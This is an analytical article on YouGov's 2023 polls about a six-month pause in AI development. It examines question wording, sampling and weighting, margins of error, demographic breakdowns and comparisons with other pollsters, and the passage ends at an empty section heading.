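# YouGov's 2023 surveys on a six-month pause in AI development

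## What did YouGov ask about a six-month AI pause?

In four surveys between April and August 2023, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support ranged from 56% to 69%, depending on the survey and on what respondents read before they answered. The idea came from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Supporters of a pause later cited YouGov's figures, but YouGov's question was much looser than the letter's proposal.

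### What the pause letter asked for

The letter's signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training means building a model by running large amounts of data through it. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model, then about two weeks old. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the letter, which had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

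Most AI work would have continued during the pause. The signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) that other research could go on, products already on the market could stay in use, and the halt concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute suggested measuring the total computation in a training run, which it described as a proxy that most researchers accept. A pause could then apply to every run above some threshold, though the institute did not propose a number.

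The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but came out on 29 March, according to DW's *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). YouGov ran its first survey five days later, on 3 April, so many respondents may have first heard of the letter from YouGov's own description of it.

### The three wordings

In its survey of 7–11 April, YouGov randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions of the question. Each version ended with the same question, which asked whether respondents would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", but the text before it differed. YouGov printed all three versions in its article on the survey.

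| Wording | What respondents read before the question | Where YouGov used it |
|---|---|---|
| Short wording | Nothing | 7–11 April (one group), June, August |
| Letter wording | A summary of the pause letter: over 1,000 "technology leaders" want researchers worldwide to halt work on "certain large-scale AI systems" for six months or longer, because of "profound risks to society and humanity" | 3 April (everyone), 7–11 April (one group) |
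| Balanced wording | The same summary, then a sentence on the critics: the letter exaggerates the risks and endangers research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits" | 7–11 April (one group) |

YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), the June survey, gave respondents five answers to choose from: strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose and not sure. Total support combines "strongly support" and "somewhat support", so it counts mild and strong supporters equally. Respondents could not answer that it depended on which kinds of AI development would be paused.

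Even the letter wording left out much of the letter, including GPT-4, the demand for verification, the safety rules and the government moratorium. Its introduction described a pause of at least six months, as the letter did, but the question itself specified a fixed six-month pause. It also used "technology leaders" as a loose label for a list that included many professors. Press reports had used similar language. The news story that Editor & Publisher excerpted opens with "more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers" and has the same quotation about profound risks.

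The quoted phrase in the critics' sentence of the balanced wording matches a statement by Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). Castro's center belongs to a think tank with industry funding. YouGov didn't give respondents this information. It presented a thousand technology leaders on one side and unnamed "critics" on the other, so the balance was incomplete, although the critics' view came last before the question.

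YouGov also changed the questions that came before the pause question. On 3 April, it followed one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the 7–11 April survey, it followed a series of questions about the end of the human race, with AI as one of nine possible causes. In the published list for June, it comes straight after a question on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. YouGov withheld 45 other questions from that survey, so the list may not show the full order. Earlier questions may still have influenced people who saw the short wording.

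### What a respondent could mean by "support"

The phrase "some kinds of AI development" sets no threshold, so it could cover training a few giant models, self-driving cars, or face recognition. YouGov also didn't specify who would enforce the pause, which was one of the main disputes that spring. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted by Axios, saw no realistic way to carry out a moratorium unless governments stepped in, which he thought would be "awful innovation policy". A respondent might support a voluntary pause by companies but oppose a federal ban, and answers to YouGov's question don't distinguish between the two.

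The question also doesn't mention the downsides of a pause. The balanced wording did mention benefits that might be lost, but only in general terms. Castro had argued more specifically in the same statement that a pause would allow China to gain an advantage. The Future of Life Institute responded to this kind of argument in its FAQs, saying that six months was too short for others to catch up and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. None of the three wordings included the argument about China or the institute's response.

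YouGov's total counts everyone who chose "somewhat support" as a supporter of the same pause, even if they had different policies in mind. Ana, who has followed the news, might picture a handful of companies agreeing to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4 until the autumn. Ben, who has never heard of GPT-4 and worries about fake videos, might picture a law that takes image generators offline for half a year. Ben's policy would affect products already on the market, which the institute had expressly exempted, and would leave OpenAI free to train a larger language model, so Ana might well oppose it.

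The vague wording can also lower the total support. Someone who takes "some kinds of AI development" to include medical research may answer "somewhat oppose" even if they don't object to the pause letter.

AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated into 2024, includes a separate YouGov survey from August 2023 on which types of AI first came to people's minds. Robots led with 20%, followed by text generation tools with 13% and chatbots with 10%. In June, 42% of YouGov's respondents said that they never used AI tools, and another 17% were not sure whether they did. These results do not show what people had in mind when they answered the pause question, but they suggest that some may not have been thinking of the large language models at the centre of the letter.

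One argument for YouGov's general wording is that a threshold in units of computation, or even a mention of GPT-4, would have meant little to many respondents, who might then have guessed. A plain question about a pause can pick up a general inclination to slow down, though a reader should not mistake this for approval of a particular policy. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that set out to replicate and extend YouGov's poll on 14 April, asked a similarly general question about a pause on certain kinds of AI research.

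In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy organisation that favours caution, ran a survey with YouGov that did mention enforcement. It asked voters about "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". AI Impacts lists 49% in support and 25% opposed, which is lower support than YouGov found with any of its own three wordings. The mention of legal force may have put some people off, but the question also had no six-month limit, covered "advanced" research as a whole and went only to voters, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of enforcement.

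### How YouGov surveys people

YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. Any adult living in the United States can join, according to YouGov's *Methodology*. The company recruits members through advertising and partner websites, pays them in points they can exchange for small sums, and chooses whom to invite to each survey. Because people choose whether to join, Americans do not all have an equal chance of being in the panel, so pollsters call samples from it nonprobability samples.

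To make up for this, YouGov uses sample matching, which YouGov (2026) describes in two steps. The company first draws a random "target sample" from a high-quality data file on the whole population. For the surveys from 7 April onwards, the file was the 2019 American Community Survey, a large government survey. For each person in the target sample, YouGov then finds the most similar panel member and interviews them instead. It measures similarity by adding up the differences in traits such as age, race and education, with more weight on the traits that matter most for the study. If the target sample contains a 50-year-old Black woman with a college degree who is registered to vote, the panel member closest to that description answers in her place.

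The method assumes that, among people with the same matching traits, those who join panels would on average give the same answers as those who do not. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it matches on so many traits. As an example of where matching fails, it says it cannot match on computer use because everyone on the panel has some experience of computers.

An online panel can miss people without computers, which may matter for a survey about AI, though the direction of any error is hard to guess. In its survey of 7–11 April, YouGov found that people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. If people without computers resemble those who rarely or never use AI tools, an online panel would mostly understate how many Americans have no opinion.

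After the interviews, YouGov counts some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population in gender, age, race, education, party, voter registration and voting in 2020. In June, these weights ranged from 0.081 to 5.744, with an average of 1, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted about 70 times as much as the least.

The margin of error is the most that chance in sampling would shift a result in 95 of 100 samples. With 2,000 people picked at random and counted equally, the margin for a result near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points. Unequal weights widen it. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights. In June s was 0.627, which gives a factor of 1.18 and a margin of 2.6 points, the figure YouGov published. The margin covers only errors from chance. YouGov warns that errors can also come from question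 wording and from differences between people who tend to take surveys and people who do not, and that weighting cannot correct for traits it leaves out.

### The one-day survey and the later ones

The survey of 3 April was much larger and faster than the rest. YouGov (2023) collected answers from 20,810 US adults and published the result the same day, without giving a margin of error or explaining the weighting. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so sampling error is a minor concern. The self-selected panel and the wording of the question are larger concerns, because they could bias the result however many people responded.

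The format resembles YouGov's Daily Questions, in which the company asks a large sample three topical questions on most weekdays. YouGov weights those results by age, gender, race, education and political party. If it weighted the 3 April survey the same way, it did not adjust for 2020 vote or voter registration, both of which it used in the later surveys.

Those later surveys each ran for five to seven days and had 1,000 to 2,000 respondents. They covered US adult citizens, whereas the first survey covered US adults and so could include non-citizens. YouGov notes that the two populations "overlap heavily but not entirely". For each later survey, YouGov published its sampling method, weighting variables and margin of error. It put the margin at about 3% for the 1,000 respondents of 7–11 April and about 4% for the 1,000 respondents of August. The April figure is close to what the formula gives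 for 1,000 people before any correction for weighting. It also applies to the whole sample, but only part of the sample saw each of the three wordings, so the margin for each wording is wider.

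## How much support did each survey find?

In all four surveys, a majority supported the pause. Total support was 69% on 3 April, when YouGov used the letter wording, and 56% or 57% each time it used the short wording.

| Dates (2023) | Sample | Wording | Support | Opposition | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 20,810 adults | Letter | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens, of whom roughly a third saw this wording | Short | 57% | 22% | about 21% |
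| 1–5 June | 2,000 adult citizens | Short | 56% | 20% | 23% |
| 21–27 August | 1,000 adult citizens | Short | 57% | about 19% | about 23% |

On 3 April, YouGov found that 41% strongly supported a pause and 28% somewhat supported it. YouGov's article on the 7–11 April survey gives only total support and opposition, so the 21% in the table is the remainder. Its article on the August survey gives only the 57% figure. The other August figures come from AI Impacts' list of polls: 36% strongly in support, 22% somewhat in support, 11% somewhat opposed and 8% strongly opposed.

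### Why some sources print 58%

In August, 36% strongly supported the pause and 22% somewhat supported it. These figures add up to 58%, but YouGov reported total support as 57%. The difference can arise because YouGov rounds each figure separately. For example, 35.6% and 21.6% would round to 36% and 22%, but their sum, 57.2%, would round to 57%.

Rounding probably also explains why sources differ on the survey of 7–11 April. YouGov's article reports 57% in support and 22% opposed, but AI Impacts lists 58% and 23%. Rethink Priorities also gives 58% as the lowest support and 23% as the highest opposition across YouGov's April wordings. Each figure is one point above YouGov's, which is consistent with adding up rounded answers. The June total, the sum of 30% and 26%, could be off by a point for the same reason.

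AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a blog post that summarises the list, contains a more serious misprint. It gives the August result as 58% "strongly support" and 22% "somewhat support", but 58% is evidently the total for both answers, and the figure for "strongly support" should be 36%. A reader who added the two printed figures would conclude that 80% of Americans wanted a pause.

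### The three comparable results

Only the three short-wording results can be compared over time. For those, YouGov asked US adult citizens the same question each time, and chose and weighted its samples in much the same way. The 3 April survey used a different wording and covered a different population, so the drop from 69% to 57% within about a week is not evidence that Americans changed their minds.

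Support for a pause stayed flat across the surveys, at 57%, 56% and 57%. Total opposition went from 22% to 20% to about 19%, a change that is also well within what chance could produce.

The surveys could have missed a change of several points in support, however, especially between April and June. If YouGov split the 1,000 respondents of 7–11 April evenly, about 330 people saw the short wording. The margin of error for a group of that size is about 5 points, or about 6 after correcting for weighting. The margin for a change between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is nearly 7 points for April to June and about 4.5 points for June to August.

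### Did support grow stronger by August?

The share of respondents who strongly supported a pause rose from 30% in June to 36% in August, while the share who somewhat supported one fell from 26% to 22%. If the change was real, the pause gained few new supporters, but some existing supporters came to feel more strongly.

The 36% comes second-hand from AI Impacts, but there are two reasons to trust it. AI Impacts copied the June answers correctly, and its August answers are consistent with YouGov's total of 57%, allowing for rounding. "Somewhat support" must have been at least 21.5% to round to 22%, and the total must have been below 57.5%, so "strongly support" was between 35.5% and 36%. In June it was between 29.5% and 30.5%. Before rounding, the increase in the samples was therefore between 5 and 6.5 points.

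To see whether sampling error could explain an increase of that size, one needs the margin of error for each survey:

- **June:** for 30% of 2,000 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000), or 2.0 points. Multiplying by 1.18, the correction for June's weights, gives 2.4 points.
- **August:** for 36% of 1,000 people, the same formula gives 3.0 points. YouGov's article puts the survey's overall margin at about 4% but does not give the spread of the weights. In YouGov's *AI Technologies* (2023), a survey of the same size from the week before, the margin was 3.6%, against 3.1% for an unweighted sample. That implies a correction of 1.16 and a margin of 3.5 points.
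- **The change:** √(2.4² + 3.5²) is about 4.2 points.

An increase of 6 points is clearly larger than that. If opinion had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about once in 200 comparisons. Even if the August survey's margin of error were a full 4 points, the margin for the change would be about 4.7 points, still below the smallest increase consistent with the rounded percentages.

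These odds overstate the evidence against sampling error, because any of the five answers could have changed and this one changed most. Allowing for all five raises the probability of a change this large by chance to as much as one in 40, which makes sampling error an unlikely but plausible explanation.

Other differences between the surveys could have produced the increase. In August, YouGov asked respondents how concerned they were about 15 possible uses and effects of AI, including deepfakes, political propaganda and job losses. At least two-thirds were concerned about each. YouGov's article does not give the order of the questions, but if this list came before the pause question, it may have turned some mild supporters into strong ones.

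The August respondents also seem to have been unusually pessimistic about AI. According to AI Impacts, 15% of them expected it to have positive effects on society and 40% expected negative ones. In YouGov's survey the previous week, also of 1,000 people, the figures were 20% and 37%. The gap on positive effects is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in a week. The gap may instead come from questions asked earlier in the survey or from who happened to take part.

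Answers about regulation support the same conclusion. In August 2023, 52% wanted AI to be "much more regulated". YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that only 41% did in March 2024. Either support for much more regulation fell within seven months or something about the August survey encouraged strong answers. The increase in strong support is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

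### Who supported the pause in June

YouGov published a breakdown by group for the June survey. The totals below come from adding rounded percentages, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Group | Strongly support | Total support | Total opposition | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 17% | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Ages 30–44 | 24% | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| Ages 45–64 | 37% | 60% | 16% | 24% |
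| Ages 65 and over | 39% | 61% | 11% | 27% |
| Democrats | 28% | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Independents | 28% | 54% | 20% | 26% |
| Republicans | 35% | 63% | 18% | 19% |
| Biden voters (2020) | 31% | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Trump voters (2020) | 45% | 70% | 14% | 16% |
| Men | 30% | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Women | 31% | 59% | 14% | 27% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents in every group in the table, but the lead varied from 18 points among adults under 30 to 56 points among Trump voters. Adults under 30 were the only group without majority support. The margin of error for that group is about 6 points, so a small majority of Americans under 30 may have supported the pause.

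The 14-point age gap is probably not due to chance, because the margin of error for that comparison is about 8 points. The gap comes entirely from strong support. People aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as people under 30 to choose "strongly support", while the younger group was more likely to choose "somewhat support".

The gap between Trump and Biden voters is nearly as wide, at 13 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Support was higher in both groups than among Americans as a whole, so it must have been lower among people who did not vote in 2020 or voted for another candidate. This may be partly because young people are less likely to vote. YouGov broke down the results by one trait at a time, so they do not separate the effects of age and politics.

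### Young people feared extinction more but supported the pause less

Younger adults were more worried than older adults that AI would cause human extinction, but less supportive of a pause. In the survey of 7–11 April, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov had already found a strong age effect of this kind on 3 April.

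This is partly because young people were more worried about extinction in general. Before the survey had mentioned any cause, 62% of adults under 30 said they were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of people aged 65 and over. Young people were also more likely to think that humanity would end within ten years, by 30% to 13%. Much of their concern about AI may therefore reflect pessimism about the future rather than their view of the technology.

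Young people were more hopeful about AI itself. In June, 45% of adults under 30 described its overall effects on society as positive and 27% as negative. Among people aged 65 and over, 19% said positive and 40% negative. Young people also had more to lose from a pause if they thought it would cover the tools they used, since 36% of them had made an AI-generated photo, compared with 3% of the oldest group.

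Trump voters were more likely than Biden voters to see AI's effects as negative (45% to 32%) and more likely to support the pause. But they were slightly less likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (56% to 61%).

These comparisons are between groups, so they do not prove that the people who disliked AI were the ones who supported the pause. But they suggest that support for a pause is a poor measure of how many people fear extinction. For example, a retired person who worries about fraud and lost jobs could want a pause without thinking much about extinction, and a student could find extinction plausible but want to keep using ChatGPT.

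Age did not have this reversed effect on every question about extinction. In June, 58% of people aged 65 and over agreed with the statement about a global priority, compared with 49% of adults under 30. That statement and the pause question are both about what the world should do, whereas the April question was about how people felt. Older Americans may be more willing to endorse precautions, even against dangers that worry them less.

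### Did YouGov ask the question again?

YouGov does not appear to have repeated the pause question after August 2023, but it did repeat the question about extinction. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the figure was 43%. YouGov may have asked other questions that day, but the published result covers only the one about extinction.

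The published results of four later surveys on AI also include no question about a pause. These are the March 2024 survey already mentioned and the surveys behind YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *AI* (2026).

| Dates | Sample (adult citizens) | Questions published | Questions withheld | Concerned about extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
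| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 19 | 62 | 39% |
| 18–21 March 2024 | 1,145 | 5 | 61 | No published result |
| 8–11 August 2025 | 1,122 | 7 | 63 | No published result |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 30 | 55 | 45% |

YouGov withheld many questions from each survey, so it could have asked the pause question again without publishing the results. The survey of 14–18 March 2024 would have been a natural place to repeat it, because that survey reused several questions from June 2023, including those on jobs, schools and how often people use AI tools. The 2026 survey covered regulation, legal liability and AI consciousness, and ended with the question about extinction.

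Concern about extinction was almost the same in 2026 as in April 2023, after a dip in 2024. That is weak evidence that support for a pause also held steady, since the most worried age group in 2023 was the least supportive. YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* (2026) includes a closer substitute, a question about speed. In that poll, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 24% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. But someone can find the pace too fast and still oppose a pause. Other pollsters have continued to ask about pauses, on different terms, as in Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025).

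The party breakdown is probably the most outdated part of the 2023 results. In June 2023, support for the pause was ten points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, with 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thinking AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from September, found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. If YouGov asked its pause question again, Democrats might well support a pause more than Republicans.

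## Did the wording create the majority?

The wording probably didn't create the majority, although it may have enlarged it. More than half of respondents supported a six-month pause even when YouGov gave them no introduction. The 69% support in the 3 April survey is harder to defend, because those respondents had just read about technology leaders who wanted a pause but not about anyone who opposed one. Readers soon raised this objection online, and YouGov tested it in part of its next survey.

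### YouGov's experiment

In its survey of 7–11 April, YouGov randomly assigned each respondent the short, letter or balanced wording. The three groups should therefore have been alike in age, politics and attitudes to AI, apart from sampling error. They also answered during the same few days and after the same earlier questions, so any difference larger than sampling error would come from the wording.

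| Wording | Support | Opposition | Neither (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Letter | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Balanced | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Support was 4 points higher among people who read about the pause letter than among people who read nothing. It was only 1 point lower among people who also read the critics' view. YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here", but limited that conclusion to the wordings it had tested.

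The short wording is good evidence that a majority existed without the letter's help. Support was 57% in a group of about 333 people, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so the low end of the range is just above half. The June survey is stronger evidence because it found 56% support among 2,000 people.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

YouGov's claim that wording had little effect is weaker, because three groups of about 333 people are too small to measure a moderate effect. The margin of error for the 4-point difference between the letter and short wordings is:

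1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333) = 7.5 points

Multiplying the margin of error by 1.18 to correct for June's unequal weights gives about 9 points. The correction could be larger. YouGov reported a margin of 3.9 points for 1,073 citizens in March 2024, which implies a factor of 1.3 and would bring the margin here close to 10 points.

With a margin of error of 9 points, the results are consistent with the letter wording having changed support by anywhere from -5 to +13 points. That range includes no effect, but it also includes a 12-point increase, the whole gap between the 69% support in the first survey and the 57% with the short wording. YouGov's data therefore can't rule out that the critics of the first question were entirely right.

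The experiment was only large enough to reliably detect a big effect. Researchers often want a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error here is about 4.5 points, so the letter wording would have had to raise support by nearly 13 points. If the true effect was 4 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in seven.

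YouGov's first survey, four days earlier, had enough respondents for a much better test. If YouGov had split those 20,810 people among the three wordings, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups would have been about 2 points.

### The same words, 69% and then 61%

YouGov also found different levels of support in its two April surveys, though both used the letter wording. Support was 69% on 3 April and 61% in the experiment a week later. The margin of error for the change is about 6 points, nearly all of it from the smaller survey, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 80 comparisons.

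The first survey's result differed from the result with the short wording by 12 points, but 8 of those points appeared without any change to the question. Something other than the wording probably changed the answers, and there are several possible causes.

YouGov pointed out that its first survey came shortly after the letter's release. Support may have dropped in April because interest faded within a week, or because people heard from critics. But support under the letter wording was high again later that year. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) put the same question to 1,099 US adults between May and July for the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and other nonhuman minds, and 69.1% supported a pause (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). If fading interest caused the April drop, later news about AI must have reversed it.

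Like YouGov's figures, the 69.1% support for a pause is a share of all respondents, including those who were not sure. For many other questions in their survey, Pauketat and colleagues left out respondents without an opinion, which raises the percentages.

The second survey left out non-citizens, but this can explain only a small part of the drop. Non-citizens make up less than a tenth of US adults, so even if all of them had supported a pause, leaving them out would have lowered support by less than 4 points.

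Respondents in the second survey answered questions about the end of humanity before the pause question. Support for a pause was lower in that survey, even though such questions might be expected to make people more cautious about AI. A pause may have seemed less urgent by contrast with other threats. Respondents had just considered nine threats, and 66% were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, compared with 46% for AI.

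Concern about extinction from AI was 46% in both surveys, although YouGov changed the order of the questions. On 3 April, it asked about extinction after the pause question, which mentioned "profound risks". In the second survey, it asked about extinction first to avoid influencing the answers. The matching results make it less likely that the second sample was simply more relaxed about AI, though YouGov changed so much else that two effects could have cancelled out.

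People who answer a one-day survey may differ from people who take longer to respond, and YouGov may have weighted the two surveys differently.

YouGov changed all of these at once, so comparing the two surveys cannot separate the effects of the changes. To measure the effect of order, for example, YouGov would have had to ask a random half of respondents about the pause first.

The 61% may also be somewhat too low by chance, since it comes from by far the smallest of the three groups that answered the letter wording. If so, the true effect of the wording was larger than 4 points. The Sentience Institute's 69.1% fits this explanation, but its respondents answered many questions about the dangers of AI and were slightly more concerned about extinction than YouGov's. That could have raised their support for a pause.

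A poll from the same week as YouGov's first survey also suggests a larger effect. In *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults on 3–6 April whether they supported "a pause on the development of advanced AI". Of these, 56% supported it, 21% opposed it and 23% had no opinion. Support was close to what YouGov found with its short wording and 13 points below what it found with its letter wording, although the dates overlap and both polls included non-citizens.

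Morning Consult's respondents were also exposed to outside influence, because an earlier question had told them that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak wanted a pause until there was confidence that the risks were manageable. But Morning Consult presented the pause as a way to "regulate" AI and set no time limit, and both choices may have put people off. The 13-point gap therefore does not isolate the effect of the letter wording.

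### A more even-handed question

YouGov's balanced wording attributed one view to more than 1,000 technology leaders and the other to unnamed critics. Elsey and Moss (2023) tried to present the two sides more equally in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, the Rethink Priorities poll of 14 April. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders". They wanted to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants.

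They estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Support was 9 points lower than with YouGov's balanced wording.

Part of the difference may come from the other survey's neutral option, which YouGov did not offer. But the share of people who took neither side was only about 4 points higher than in YouGov's balanced group, and opposition was 5 points higher. A neutral option alone would probably reduce both support and opposition. The more equal description of the two camps, the sample, or both could plausibly explain the rest.

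Elsey and Moss recruited 2,523 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for payment, and analysed the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed two attention checks. They then used multilevel regression and poststratification. This method estimates how answers vary with traits such as age, education, party and state. It predicts the answer for each combination of traits and averages the predictions, weighting each by how common that combination is in the population. The method can correct for a sample with too many young graduates, but not for a difference between Prolific users and other people with the same traits.

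Elsey and Moss worried that many people had never thought about the subject and might be giving "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot. But in their data, people's answers about a pause fit their other beliefs about AI. After adjusting for demographic traits, people were more likely to support a pause if they expected AI to do harm, worried about it more, or thought it more likely to cause extinction within 50 years. People who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. This consistency is some evidence that the wording alone didn't produce the answers.

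The age pattern also appears with different wording and a different pollster. In Morning Consult's poll, 67% of people aged 65 and over supported a pause, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 34. Among the 251 adults born in 1997 or later, 37% were in favour and 38% against. Elsey and Moss likewise found the most support in the oldest group, but no clear difference by party.

### Changing the policy instead of the introduction

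In its experiment, YouGov changed what people read before the question but always asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Answers differed much more when pollsters asked about different policies.

The clearest example is the survey of 1,001 voters that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute on 18–21 July 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Its questions about slowing AI went to voters in the same survey, so differences in date or polling method cannot explain the gaps between them. AI Impacts lists these results:

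| What voters chose or supported | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Going "slowly and deliberately" instead of speeding up (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% |
| Slowing down development and deployment instead of doing both more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| Agreeing that it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% | 26% |
| A "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

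Support fell by 33 points from the mildest question to the one about a legally enforced pause, while the largest gap in YouGov's experiment was 4 points. Almost everyone can agree to go slowly because it commits them to nothing specific, whereas a legal pause means that a government enforces it and research stops.

The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy organisation, so its choice of headline matters. Its *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* leads with the 72% who wanted to slow AI down, against 8% who wanted to speed it up, although AI Impacts lists 12% for that question and 8% for the one about going slowly. The institute's later release, *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*, reported that "about half of voters" chose the legal pause and that Republicans backed such a pause by two to one.

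The questions about slowing down also gave voters a choice between two directions, and adding a middle option can change the results. In March 2023, just before the pause letter, the polling company Public First asked 2,052 people about the pace of AI development. According to AI Impacts, 33% wanted to slow it, 11% wanted to accelerate it and 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace. The letter and the news that followed may have changed some minds by July, but they probably don't explain the whole difference between 33% and 72%.

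Public First also asked about "banning new research into AI", which 24% considered a good idea and 48% a bad one. A ban can be popular, however, if the question makes its target sound dangerous. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which uses the Sentience Institute's data, puts support for banning the development of AI that is smarter than humans at 63%. That figure excludes people without an opinion, but excluding them from Public First's results would still leave only a third in favour of its ban.

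In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71% of those with an opinion agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". When the statement began "I oppose" instead, 37% agreed. The two figures add up to more than 100%, which suggests that some people agree with whatever statement they see. YouGov's question is less open to this problem because YouGov asked whether people "support or oppose" a pause.

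The Sentience Institute also tested a version of the pause question that mentioned only the letter's critics and the economic and social benefits they expected from AI research. Even with this one-sided wording, 65.9% supported a pause, about 3 points fewer than with the letter wording. If the same people answered both versions, some may have tried to be consistent, which would have narrowed the gap.

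The table below compares 2023 poll results for pause questions with different wordings. It omits YouGov's June and August surveys, which repeated the short wording with almost the same results. The last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure, because the polls offered different ways to avoid taking a side.

| Poll (2023) | Question | Support | Opposition | Support among those who took a side |
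|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Letter wording | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| Morning Consult, 3–6 April | Pause on advanced AI | 56% | 21% | 73% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Letter wording | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Balanced wording | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Short wording | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders against "other" leaders | 51% | 25% | 67% |
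| AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July | Legally enforced pause | 49% | 25% | 66% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every row. Whether they were also a majority of all respondents depended on the question. The 3 April result is by far the highest in the table, so it is a poor single figure for support in 2023.

### What polls found in 2025 and 2026

Later polls mostly asked about the pace of AI, though in 2025 Verasight reported broad support for a temporary pause on more powerful systems. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll from autumn 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. When YouGov asked about speed in 2026, 63% chose "too quickly".

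This is probably an increase since 2023, when 49% of the Sentience Institute's respondents thought the pace was too fast. The 2023 survey allowed people to say they were not sure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers, which may explain part of the difference. But about a tenth of YouGov's respondents in 2026 chose none of the three answers, and the share who thought the pace was too fast was still well above 49%.

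None of YouGov's three wordings mentioned the argument that a pause would help China. The AP-NORC poll also gives a hint about how that argument might affect support. Slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China on AI a highly important task for the US government. About eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar share for protecting American workers. Mentioning China might therefore reduce support for a pause, but many people would weigh competition with China against goals they consider more important. Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll does not show what they would choose if the goals conflicted.

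People can think AI is developing too fast without supporting a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A six-month pause is somewhere between the two, since it stops some work temporarily to slow progress overall. YouGov's 2023 respondents could only support or oppose the pause. If they could also have chosen slower development without a halt, some of the 57% might have preferred that.

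## How did supporters of a pause use the results?

Supporters of a pause made little use of YouGov's own results. People worried about AI risk shared the 69% figure online within days, but campaign groups later cited mostly other polls. One was the July 2023 survey that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, and some people who repeated its figures credited only YouGov.

### The first reactions online

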